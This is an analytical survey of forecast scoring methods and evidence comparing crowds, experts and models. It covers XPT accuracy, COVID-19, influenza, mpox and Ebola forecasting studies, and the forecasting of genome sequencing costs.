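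The WIS and the log score can rank forecasts differently when the outcome is far from what all of them predicted. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of about 31 to one with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of about 27, when the outcome is 190. The first forecast has the better log score (−9.37 against −9.69, where higher is better in this version) because its wider spread put slightly more probability at 190. The second has the better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was nearer to the outcome, and it would have been more useful to someone ordering hospital beds. AI has had many surprises, so whether a scoring rule rewards closeness matters when evaluating AI forecasts.

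### Why exponential trends need a log scale

Suppose the outcome is 1,000 and two people forecast 50 and 100. The first forecast is too low by a factor of twenty and the second by a factor of ten. Their absolute errors, 950 and 900, are nearly the same, but their errors in base-10 logarithms are 1.30 and 1.00.

The log error also measures the error in the growth rate that a forecast implies. If the quantity rose from 1 to 1,000 in three years, it grew tenfold a year. A forecast of 100 implied growth of 4.6 times a year, and a forecast of 50 implied 3.7 times. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that the log error equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the length of the forecast.

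Absolute error penalizes overestimating exponential growth more than underestimating it. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, it reaches 1,000 after three years. Someone who expects fivefold growth a year forecasts 125, and someone who expects twentyfold growth forecasts 8,000. Both have the yearly factor wrong by two, but their absolute errors are 875 and 7,000, so the person who expected too much growth gets a penalty eight times as large. On a log scale the penalties are equal. A group that habitually underestimates exponential growth will therefore look better on a linear scale than it should.

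If a tournament asks about training compute in 2024 and again in 2030, when the figure may be hundreds of times larger, errors on the 2030 question will dominate the average. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale weights the two questions more equally.

Bosse and colleagues applied the transformation to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a collection of forecasts from many teams, and found that it changed the ranking of the models. On the log scale, missing the start of an upswing counted for more and missing the downturn after a peak counted for less. They recommend log scores as a complement to ordinary ones, since a hospital planner does care about absolute numbers of patients. (Scoring on a log scale shouldn't be confused with the log score above, which takes the logarithm of a probability.)

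Log scales are better suited to forecasts of compute and prices than to forecasts of percentages that can't exceed 100. If a system scores 99 percent on a benchmark, forecasts of 90 and 98 percent look close together on both linear and log scales, even though the first implies ten times the actual failure rate and the second implies twice.

### Comparing scores across questions

A forecaster can get a lower, and therefore better, average Brier score just by answering easier questions. If events on one list happen 5 percent of the time, anyone who says 5 percent every time will average 0.0475, so a score of 0.05 there is slightly worse than that constant forecast. On a list where half the events happen, saying 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so a score of 0.20 is a real improvement. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores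 are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same situations.

One remedy is a skill score, which measures how far a forecaster got from a reference forecast towards perfection:

skill = (reference score − forecaster's score) / (reference score − perfect score).

A skill score is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one that matches the reference, and negative for anything worse. In the example above, the skill scores are −0.05 and 0.20. Skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. For the Brier skill score, however, the advantage from gaming it becomes negligible over many independent questions.

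The baseline a forecast is compared with matters as much as the score. Metaculus' baseline score compares forecasts with chance, defined as 50 percent on a yes-or-no question and a flat distribution over the permitted range of a quantity. Metaculus acknowledges that a flat distribution is fairly easy to beat. If a series has grown steadily for a decade, a forecaster can beat it just by looking at a graph of past values. Simple forecasts such as "no change" or "the trend continues" are harder to beat, so comparing with them gives a better indication of whether human judgement added anything.

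Metaculus' peer score instead compares forecasters with one another. It is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so the scores on any question add up to zero. If only the two forecasters from the table had answered, and the event had happened, they would have scored −150 and +150. This corrects for difficulty, since a hard question is hard for everyone. But the score also depends on who else answered, so a good score among casual users may reflect less skill than a poor one among professionals.

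To score forecasts of quantities, analysts often divide each error by a standard deviation so that errors in dollars, FLOP and percentages can be averaged together. The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of study results, divides by a baseline standard deviation. An error of 10 counts as 2 if the standard deviation is 5, but as 0.25 if it is 40. Dividing instead by the spread of the forecasts would inflate errors on the questions where forecasters agreed most.

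More elaborate adjustments estimate question difficulty and forecaster skill together. Item-response models, which psychologists developed for exams, rate a question as hard if good forecasters miss it and a forecaster as good if they do well on hard questions. These models need many people answering overlapping sets of questions. When people skip questions, scorers also have to decide how to score the missing answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues fill in an AI system's missing answers with the crowd's forecast on questions from forecasting markets and platforms, and with 50 percent on questions drawn from datasets.

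A single average score doesn't show why a forecaster did well. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, while sharpness is how close the forecasts are to 0 or 100 percent. Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. One person says 30 percent for all of them. Another says 90 percent for 25 events, of which 22 or 23 happen, and 10 percent for the other 75, of which 7 or 8 happen. Both are well calibrated, but the second is sharper and has a better Brier score, about 0.09 compared with 0.21. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as maximizing sharpness while staying calibrated.

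The usual check on the calibration of interval forecasts is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a good score. Bracher and colleagues compared two influenza models and found that the first model's 80 percent intervals contained 88 percent of the outcomes, while the second's contained all of them. The second model had the better weighted interval score (WIS) despite its excessive coverage, because its intervals were about as narrow as the first's and it received smaller penalties for misses.

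### Scoring agreement

The simplest measure of how close a crowd is to the experts, which these scoring rules don't measure, is the distance between the two medians on a scale that suits the quantity. For compute, that is the ratio of the medians or the difference between their logarithms. For probabilities, percentage points can mislead near 0 and 100. A rise from 2 to 9 percent multiplies the odds by 4.8, while a rise from 52 to 59 percent, also seven points, multiplies them by only 1.3.

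Proper scoring rules give a more principled measure of the distance between two forecasts. Gneiting and Raftery define a divergence, which is how much worse a forecaster should expect to score by submitting someone else's forecast instead of their own. Under the Brier score, the divergence between forecasts p and q is (p − q)², which is 0.0049 for both 2 versus 9 percent and 52 versus 59 percent. Under the log score, someone who believes 9 percent should expect to lose 0.068 by submitting 2 percent, while someone who believes 59 percent should expect to lose only 0.010 by submitting 52 percent. The log divergence also depends on direction, so someone who believes 2 percent should expect to lose 0.043 by submitting 9 percent.

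Medians don't show how spread out the answers are, so a second score measures how much the two groups' answers overlap. The analyst sorts the answers into bands, calculates the share of each group's answers in each band, and adds up the smaller share from each band. The figures below are invented.

| Forecast | Experts | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| 20 to 40 | 20% | 15% | 50% |
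| 40 to 60 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 60 to 80 | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Over 80 | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Overlap with experts | | 50% | 55% |

Crowd A's median is in the same band as the experts' median, but most of its members hold views that few experts share. Crowd B's answers overlap slightly more with the experts', even though its median is one band lower. Reporting only the medians would make Crowd A look like the clear match.

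Failing to find a difference between two groups' forecasts is weaker evidence of agreement than showing that the forecasts are close. When a study has few respondents, or their answers vary widely, even a large gap between the medians may not be statistically significant. To claim agreement, a study has to show that the plausible range for the gap is narrow and close to zero.

### Accuracy in the XPT

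The Forecasting Research Institute scored superforecasters and domain experts on the same 38 XPT questions once the outcomes were known. This is the best test of the two groups so far. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the differences were not statistically significant. On a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Experts forecasting in their own field did almost exactly as well as superforecasters. The college graduates from the separate public survey did far worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. Participants spent months discussing the questions, which may explain part of that gap, so it can't be attributed to expertise or talent alone.

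Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, enough to move an average forecaster to about the 84th percentile. Pooling forecasts this way mattered much more than whether they came from superforecasters or experts.

Individual forecasters did not beat a baseline of "no change" or one that continued the existing trend. The median forecasts showed weak signs of beating "no change", but not trend extrapolation. The institute's explanation is that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters have little to gain by departing from the baseline on such questions, and this result doesn't show how well they would forecast a trend that was about to change.

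Thirty-eight questions is a small sample for comparing two groups of forecasters. If the gap between the groups' scores varies from question to question with standard deviation s, the average gap over 38 independent questions has a standard error of s/√38, or about 0.16s, and must be at least about a third of s to be statistically significant. The effective sample is smaller than 38 because the questions weren't independent. Several AI questions depended on the same burst of progress, so a group that underestimated it was wrong on all of them.

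The mix of topics is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to AI. On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. On the AI benchmarks, both groups underestimated progress, and the experts were closer. Because these advantages can cancel out in an average, the two groups can be about equally accurate overall even if experts are better at forecasting AI.

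The choice of scale also affects the comparison on carbon capture. The experts' absolute error was nearly twice the superforecasters' (0.59 against 0.31), but their error on a log scale was only 18 percent larger, because both forecasts were wrong by a factor of thirty or more.

The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-run catastrophic risk, which means the scores so far are little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

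### Scoring people on what others will say

Accuracy prizes can't be awarded until the outcomes are known. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the XPT's organisers would award their prizes for the 2024 and 2030 questions only after those dates.

Intersubjective scoring compares a forecaster's answers with other people's answers instead of the outcome, so forecasts can be scored before the outcome is known. The XPT's reciprocal scoring is one form of it. The case for it is that a careful group's median is usually a decent estimate of the truth, so someone who wants to predict that median has a reason to think hard about the question itself. It can also help identify skilled forecasters when there isn't time to wait for results, and Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) count intersubjective measures as one of five kinds of evidence for doing this.

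Rewarding panelists for matching the group's forecast discourages them from reporting disagreement. A panelist who thinks an event has a 40 percent chance but expects everyone else to say 10 percent can expect to score best by answering 10. If several people privately think 40 and all reason this way, the published forecasts will cluster around 10 and nobody will learn that the panel was divided. When the whole group shares a bias, the person closest to the truth gets the worst score. Because this scoring pulls answers together, some of the measured agreement between crowds and experts may come from the incentive.

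Until a question from a forecasting platform resolves, ForecastBench scores each forecast by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the day before. Karger, Chen and colleagues reason that crowd forecasts move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. This method makes more sense for a question that closes next week than for one that closes in five years, but once the question resolves, the forecast is scored against the real outcome instead.

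Answers to intersubjective questions are also easy to misreport. LEAP asked its panelists what share of the panel would choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario in 2030, and the institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects 30 percent of panelists to pick a scenario will answer 30 whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure of that estimate.

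The blogger titotal then worked through the problem and raised it with the institute. The report had mixed up three different questions. The table uses invented figures to show how one person could honestly give a different answer to each. This person thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, they expect 85 percent of panelists to say so and see a 90 percent chance that "rapid" will be the most popular choice. If it isn't, they still expect 25 percent to say "rapid" and see a 15 percent chance that it will be the most popular choice.

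| Question | Where it appeared | This person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | Main text of the report | 20% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | A footnote | 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 15 = 30% |
| What share of panelists will choose "rapid"? | The survey itself | 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 25 = 37% |

Even with the question settled, the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the institute scores squared errors, as titotal says it does, the best answer is 37 percent, because that is the average and the average minimises expected squared error. If it scored absolute errors, the best answer would be 25 percent, the share this person expects in the more likely case.

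The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design, arguing that the panel's future vote can be checked, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also pointed out that its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence, and titotal accepted that the mistake affected one of 18 questions.

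The new wording matches the question, but it can't show what respondents meant. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster on the panel said he had misread it. Some of the answers behind the 23 percent are probably predictions of a vote and others are probabilities of rapid progress, and nobody can separate them now. titotal proposed asking panelists directly how likely each scenario is, and asking separately how the panel would vote, so that the institute could score the vote predictions and learn what people believe from the direct answers.

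## Crowd and expert forecasts of epidemics

During most epidemics, health agencies publish weekly counts of cases, hospital admissions or deaths, so researchers can often score a forecast within a month of receiving it. Since 2014, researchers have collected forecasts of influenza, chikungunya, Ebola, COVID-19 and mpox from volunteers, users of forecasting platforms and public health specialists. Some studies compare a crowd with domain experts and others with computer models, but very few do both.

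### Experts against laypeople

Experts outperformed laypeople most clearly in the first months of COVID-19. In *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) report a survey of 140 UK experts and 2,086 members of the UK public, nearly all of whom answered in April 2020. The experts were mostly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, with 19 epidemiologists among them. Everyone forecast four quantities for the end of 2020. Some laypeople had trouble with the instructions, so the researchers mainly compared the experts with the 524 laypeople who did best on a numeracy test.

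| Median forecast | Outcome | Experts | Numerate laypeople | All laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 30 | 40 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 30 | 50 |

All three groups expected far too few deaths, and the experts' median was only slightly closer than that of the numerate laypeople. But the two groups' estimates of infections differed by a factor of five. The laypeople thought infection was much rarer and much deadlier than it was, and these errors partly cancel, since 3 percent of 800,000 infections is 24,000 deaths. A survey about deaths alone would have missed the disagreement about infections.

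Combining the experts' forecasts helped with infections but not with deaths. The typical expert's forecast of infections was wrong by a factor of 3.2, while the experts' median was wrong by a factor of 1.6, because some experts were too high and others too low. For deaths, both factors were 2.5. Hardly any experts' forecasts of deaths were far too high, so the median kept their shared bias.

Experts were also less overconfident than laypeople, but still badly overconfident. Each person gave a range that they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer. For UK deaths, the outcome fell inside 36 percent of the experts' ranges, 16 percent of the numerate laypeople's and 10 percent of all laypeople's.

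Of the four outcomes, only deaths were counted. The researchers calculated the other three from fatality rates estimated by a team at Imperial College London, a method that may have favoured people who reason as epidemiologists do. The laypeople also had no forecasting practice and little incentive to be accurate. Recchia and colleagues say their result does not show that experts would beat a large group of practised forecasters.

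The evidence on practised forecasters is thin and mixed. In early May 2020, surveyed US disease modellers and Metaculus users both forecast US COVID-19 deaths by the end of the year. The modellers' median was 256,000 and the Metaculus median was 197,000. The actual number was about 380,000, so the modellers were closer. Both groups' 80 percent intervals contained the outcome, but the Metaculus interval was much narrower. However, Recchia and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which Metaculus users seem to have beaten disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions.

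*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* is the fullest comparison because it scores experts, non-experts and models on the same targets. The researchers ran a public tournament for 13 weeks from May to August 2021, in which people forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead for small cash prizes. Of the 90 participants, 21 said they had professional experience in disease modelling or a related field. The table shows the weighted interval score of each group's median forecast two weeks ahead. The combined crowd scores 1, and higher scores are worse.

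| | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, ordinary scale | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Cases, log scale | 1.08 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, ordinary scale | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| Deaths, log scale | 1.29 | 1.06 |

The experts did better in three of the four rows, mostly by a small margin, and combining everyone's forecasts did better than using either group's alone. The experts also seemed less overconfident about cases, since their 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 77 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for non-experts. But with only 13 weekly outcomes, those percentages amount to 10 weeks and 7 weeks, so the evidence for a real difference is weak.

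The gap between experts and others was far smaller in the tournament than in the survey by Recchia and colleagues. The tournament's non-experts had chosen to enter, could see the latest counts on a chart, and had to forecast only a few weeks ahead. The survey asked members of the public to make forecasts about a new disease almost nine months ahead. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap, but the two studies can't show which did.

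### Crowds against models

Volunteers did well against statistical models at forecasting influenza. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes Epicast, a website where 48 volunteers forecast the 2014–15 US flu season and 23 forecast the next one. They ranged from laypeople to epidemiologists. Each week they saw a chart of the share of patients with flu-like symptoms in the current and past seasons, and drew the rest of the current season's curve by hand. They did this for the whole country and for ten regions, without seeing one another's forecasts, and Epicast took the median.

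Across all targets, Epicast's median forecast was closer to the outcome than each of four statistical systems more often than not. It did best at forecasting the next four weeks. One of the systems was closer more often on the timing and height of the season's peak, and nearly all of them gave better probabilities for the peak, as measured by the log score. One possible reason is that Epicast collected only single best guesses and treated the spread among them as the crowd's uncertainty. If everyone draws the same outcome because they give it a 60 percent chance, the spread is close to zero and the combined forecast is much too confident.

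In both seasons, Epicast was nevertheless among the winners of the flu contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Farrow and colleagues also found that the experts among the volunteers were slightly more accurate on average than the rest.

For COVID-19, researchers usually compared crowds with an ensemble, a combined forecast from many teams' models. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) collected forecasts for 21 weeks from October 2020. The table shows their results for forecasts two weeks ahead alongside those from the UK tournament. A score below 1 means the crowd beat the ensemble.

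| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland, ordinary scale | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| UK, ordinary scale | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| UK, log scale | 0.91 | 0.97 |

The crowd for Germany and Poland consisted largely of specialists. Of its 32 members, 17 called themselves experts, and Bosse and colleagues recruited mostly from a disease-modelling centre in London. A typical target had six forecasters, and the only two people who took part every week also co-wrote the study. The crowd's good score on cases is therefore better evidence about specialists' judgement than about the public's.

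In the UK, whether the crowd or the ensemble scored better depended on whether forecasts were scored on the ordinary scale or the log scale. The ensemble's case forecasts tended to be lower than the crowd's, which reduced its penalties on the ordinary scale when cases fell after a peak in July. On the log scale, those low forecasts received larger penalties while cases were rising. The ensemble also included the crowd's forecast, typically as one of about nine, so the two were not fully independent.

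Bosse and colleagues suggest that models did better on deaths because they can calculate the delay between a reported case and a death. Evidence from the United States suggests the opposite. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) pooled forecasts from 71 users of Metaculus and 333 users of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. In six monthly surveys from January to June 2021, participants forecast cases, hospital admissions, deaths, vaccinations and the prevalence of new variants up to three weeks ahead.

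The crowd's median forecast of deaths was off by 7 percent on average, compared with 10 percent for an ensemble of up to 48 models. For cases, the crowd was off by 33.5 percent and the ensemble by 32.8 percent. Codi and colleagues conclude that crowds often outperform models, but their crowd was closer in only 7 of the 12 comparisons on cases and deaths, about what chance would produce. The data support the weaker claim that the two were about equally accurate. The study did not compare the crowd with a separate panel of experts.

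A crowd also beat models at forecasting mpox, though these models were much simpler. *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,275 forecasts that 442 Metaculus users made between May and July 2022. The questions covered total cases in Europe, the United States and Canada, the number of countries and US states affected, and whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency. The researchers compared the forecasts of the five counts with three baselines: no change, a straight-line trend and steady doubling.

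The crowd beat all three baselines from two to eight weeks ahead, but a forecast of no change beat it one week ahead. The researchers fitted these baselines afterwards and did not intend them as serious attempts to forecast mpox. Only one of the disease modellers they had invited confirmed taking part, so the study can't show how close the crowd was to expert opinion.

Some of the crowd's success may have been accidental. On several questions, forecasters drew their distributions on a logarithmic scale, which produced a long upper tail they may not have intended. The outbreak turned out larger than most of them expected, but it fell within that tail.

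The lower tails of the forecasts were less helpful. A week before the question on Canadian cases closed, the crowd still gave a 10 percent chance to a total of 38 or fewer, although Canada had already reported 260. Metaculus did not let users give any range a probability of zero, which may explain some of this.

### Experts against models

Farrow and colleagues asked 12 specialists, rather than the public, to forecast chikungunya, which had only recently reached the Americas. From August 2014 to January 2015, the specialists forecast total cases in 55 countries and territories. Even one week ahead, fewer than a third of their combined forecasts came within 10 percent of the outcome, compared with nearly half for the flu volunteers. The panel's entry ranked in the top quarter of an official contest but was not among the six winners. The panel had more expertise than the flu crowd, so a lack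 of expertise can't explain its weaker result.

Ebola specialists also forecast about as well as models. For *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 specialists monthly during the last part of the 2018–2020 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The specialists gave probabilities that an area would have at least 2, 6, 10 or 20 cases in the next calendar month. Their average forecast had a Brier score similar to those of two models that simulated spread between areas. The models tended to rank areas by risk better. The study did not compare the specialists with laypeople.

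The specialists overestimated some risks and underestimated others. In December they thought the Mandima area had a 72 percent chance of at least two cases, and it had none. In January they gave the Beni area no chance of reaching 20 cases, and it had 22. The method may have contributed to these errors. Each specialist distributed 20 chips, each worth 5 percent, among ranges of case numbers, so a specialist who thought an outcome had a 2 percent chance had to choose between 0 and 5 percent.

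Hoyt, Bergren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Traditional Surveillance*, tested quick expert judgement on influenza strains. At a November 2024 workshop, 114 public health officials, epidemiologists and modellers had five minutes per question to forecast the coming flu season in Pennsylvania. One question was about the share of cases that would be H3, a type that often causes more severe illness. The actual share was 40 percent. The experts had given a 25 percent probability to the range that contained it, while a simple computer model had given 6 percent.

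The other question was about the peak number of hospital admissions, which turned out to be 4,318, more than three times the highest peak of the previous three seasons. The experts gave the correct range a 5 percent chance and the model gave it 7 percent. The experts were better at recognizing that a very low peak was unlikely, giving a peak below 200 a 3 percent chance, compared with the model's 21 percent. Hoyt and colleagues had no non-experts for comparison, and two questions about one season in one state are weak evidence about expertise in general.

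### Combining people and models

If people and models make different mistakes, combining their forecasts should help. In *Chimeric forecasting*, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) tested this on six US case counts and six death counts. They combined human forecasts from the Metaculus and Good Judgment Open surveys of early 2021 with forecasts from 46 models, and called the combination a chimeric ensemble.

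The method averages quantiles, the values below which a forecaster puts a given share of the probability. Suppose a model's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for weekly cases are 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, and a person's are 300,000, 400,000 and 600,000. With equal weights, the combined percentiles are 250,000, 350,000 and 500,000. The researchers also tried weights chosen to give the best average score on earlier surveys.

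Missing forecasts were a serious problem. On average, human forecasters had skipped 71 percent of the targets by the date the models' forecasts were due, compared with 34 percent for the models. The researchers therefore tried two rules for whom to include and five ways of filling the gaps, such as using the average of everyone else's forecasts. They also ran a version with only the forecasters who had answered everything.

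The best version improved the weighted interval score for cases by about 6,100 compared with models alone, a statistically significant difference. The score is measured in weekly cases, which numbered about 1.1 million in the first survey's target week and 90,000 in the last. One significant result among so many versions is weak evidence. The simplest version, which used complete records and equal weights, improved the score by about 2,800, which could easily be due to chance. For deaths, most versions did no better than models alone or did worse. McAndrew and colleagues call the work exploratory, and it should count as a reason to run a larger test.

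In all six surveys, the crowd's median for cases and the models' median were either both too high or both too low, which helps to explain the small gain. Averaging the two could protect against relying on the worse one, but it couldn't cancel their errors.

The UK tournament combined human judgment with modelling in a more complex way. Participants could forecast the reproduction number (the average number of people each infected person infects), starting from a model's estimate. Software then simulated the resulting cases and calculated deaths as a fixed share of earlier cases.

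People who used this method to forecast cases scored about as well as they did when forecasting cases directly. For deaths, the method's penalty was about twice the model ensemble's. Participants could preview the cases their forecast implied but not the deaths, and they couldn't adjust the death rate, which was probably changing quickly at the time as vaccination and the Delta variant spread.

Adding these forecasts to the direct ones still slightly improved the score for deaths on the log scale, but made it worse on the ordinary scale. A poor set of forecasts can therefore improve a combination if its errors differ enough from those of the others.

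### Where forecasts failed

Forecasts of cases were least reliable around turning points. Suppose cases have been growing by 50 percent a week and then start to fall by 30 percent a week. A forecast based on continued growth will be too high by a factor of 2.1 (1.5/0.7) after one week, 4.6 after two weeks, and 21 after four.

Something like this happened in the UK, where reported cases peaked on 17 July 2021. People and models forecast too few cases while the numbers were rising, then all forecast far too many for the three weeks after the peak. Flu forecasters on Epicast also had trouble with peaks, and their forecasts for two, three and four weeks ahead were least accurate when the week they were forecasting was at or near the peak.

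Forecasts made further ahead were also less accurate. Epicast's forecasts were within 10 percent of the outcome almost half the time one week ahead, but only about a quarter of the time four weeks ahead. For chikungunya, more than half the forecasts made ten weeks ahead were wrong by over 50 percent. In the UK tournament, the crowd's forecasts of cases matched or beat the model ensemble on the log scale two weeks ahead, but were worse than the ensemble on both scales four weeks ahead.

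*Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* says researchers generally think accuracy falls rapidly beyond a month. Small differences in transmission compound, and people change how much contact they have with others, by choice or because governments tell them to. Because of these changes in contact, *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* focused on forecasts one and two weeks ahead.

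Forecasts of new outbreaks had large errors even before any turning point. In mid-March 2020, 18 US disease modellers forecast the country's total reported cases as of 29 March. Their combined 80 percent interval ran from 10,500 to 81,500, but the outcome was about 139,000. The mpox crowd also expected too few cases, and the values that individuals considered most likely tended to follow the latest reported count. Experts on the 2014 Ebola outbreak expected more deaths than occurred, so these underestimates may not justify raising forecasts of new outbreaks in general.

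Forecasts can also fail when past patterns change. After the UK's July peak in cases, both human forecasters and models predicted that deaths would fall, as they had after earlier peaks. Deaths instead kept rising slowly, probably because immunity had weakened the link between infection and death.

In the study by Codi and colleagues, the crowd's forecasts were least accurate for variants, with an average error of 57 percent. Percentage errors exaggerate how poorly the crowd did, because some variants were still rare. The largest error, 153 percent, was a difference of only 14 percentage points. The crowd still gave a probability of about 40 percent to an mpox emergency one week before the World Health Organization declared one.

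### What probably helped

The benefit of short horizons is the best tested. Several studies scored the same crowd on the same quantity at different horizons, so differences in topic or forecasters can't explain why later weeks were harder to predict. But nobody has shown that a short horizon is enough by itself. The US modellers in March 2020 were forecasting less than two weeks ahead, and their forecasts were still inaccurate.

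Published model forecasts gave people a starting point, but researchers have only partly tested its effect. The CDC has run its flu forecasting contest since 2013, and *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes similar efforts for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19. Participants in the UK tournament could consult any model, so some of the agreement between crowds and models may have come from copying. The reproduction number exercise gave people a model's estimate to adjust, which made little difference for most of those who also forecast cases directly. But participants chose which method to use, and the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with no models to consult.

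The evidence that frequent public data helps forecasters is indirect and comes from comparing diseases. Farrow and colleagues think their method works best for events that recur, have a long record and come with up-to-date counts. Influenza met all three conditions, while chikungunya had no local history and its counts arrived late and irregularly. But forecasters also had to predict running totals for chikungunya, in which errors accumulate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. Codi and colleagues suspect that their crowd did badly on variants because it had few related signals to follow, but they did not test this.

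Forecasters also appear to benefit from known dynamics, though this is an inference. A flu season usually rises and falls once each winter, so the curves of past seasons are a useful guide to the current one. The mpox outbreak spread in new ways and was far larger than any before it, and forecasters underestimated it. Farrow and colleagues warn that showing people past seasons probably harms their forecasts when a season is highly unusual. Showing past curves to only half the forecasters would test how much this matters, but none of these studies did so.

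The effect of having many resolved questions is the least certain. Weekly targets in many regions give forecasters and organisers hundreds of outcomes to learn from. In the surveys by Codi and colleagues, the crowd's error on cases fell from 58 percent in the first month to 15 percent in the last. But it reached 73 percent in the fifth month, and the first month may have been harder, since the models also forecast too many cases in January. Farrow and colleagues found a small improvement when they gave more weight to people who had been accurate before, but it was not statistically significant. In the UK tournament, participants received weekly emails about their past performance, but the median participant submitted only one forecast.

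## Forecasts of biotechnology costs and capabilities

Unlike epidemics, which rise and fall within months, technologies often keep improving for years. One of the best-documented examples is the falling cost of sequencing a human genome (reading all of a person's DNA). In 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) began collecting cost figures from the sequencing centres it funds, so we can check how well a forecaster would have done by extending the trend.

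### A steady decline and a sudden break

Between September 2001 and October 2007, the cost per genome fell by about 35 percent a year, from $95 million to $7.1 million. It then fell to $343,000 within a year and to $29,000 by October 2010. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute the faster decline to the data's switch in January 2008 to a second generation of sequencing machines, which worked differently from the older ones.

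The table shows what someone would have forecast three years ahead by assuming the cost would keep falling at its average yearly rate.

| Forecast made in | Trend measured since | Forecast | Actual cost | Error of the trend | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | 2001 | $3.8 million | $7.1 million | 1.9 times too low | 2.6 times too high |
| October 2007 | 2001 | $2.0 million | $29,092 | 68 times too high | 246 times too high |
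| October 2010 | 2007 | $118 | $5,096 | 43 times too low | 5.7 times too high |

Extrapolating the decline in cost worked fairly well while the decline was steady. In October 2007, biologists and laypeople who extrapolated the same trend would have agreed almost perfectly, but their forecasts would have been too high by a factor of 68. Three years later, people who extrapolated the new, steeper trend would have made a similar mistake in the other direction. Using the whole record since 2001 would have given a forecast of about $2,000, which was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but nothing in the graph showed which period to use.

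The centres began reporting the number and types of their machines in 2005, and NHGRI often gathered data on new machines before the centres used them for routine work. People inside the field therefore had some warning that a change was coming, though they may not have foreseen its size.

The size of the break also depends on how NHGRI defined the cost per genome. Sequencing centres read each stretch of DNA several times to catch errors and fit the pieces together. NHGRI assumed six readings until 2007, ten in January 2008 and thirty from April 2008, when the machines were reading much shorter pieces. Between October 2007 and October 2008, the cost of raw sequence fell 104-fold, but the cost per genome fell only 21-fold. A forecaster who predicted the new machines' performance exactly but assumed six readings would have been wrong about the cost per genome by a factor of five.

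### Forecasting the next price

In Metaculus' *Will the cost of sequencing a human genome fall below $500*, 79 people forecast whether this would happen by mid-2016. Their final forecast was a 51 percent chance, but it didn't happen. NHGRI's figures for raw sequence in May 2016 imply a cost of about $1,200.

At 51 percent, the crowd leaned only slightly toward the wrong outcome, but it seems to have been more confident earlier. Metaculus gave it a baseline score of −80.7. A constant forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0, and a constant forecast of 71 percent would have scored about as badly as the crowd did.

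In the 2022 Our World in Data tournament, two crowds forecast costs for later years. The Pro Forecasters' median was about $357 for 2023 and $244 for 2025, in 2021 dollars. The public tournament's figures were about $303 and $191, or 15 percent and 22 percent lower.

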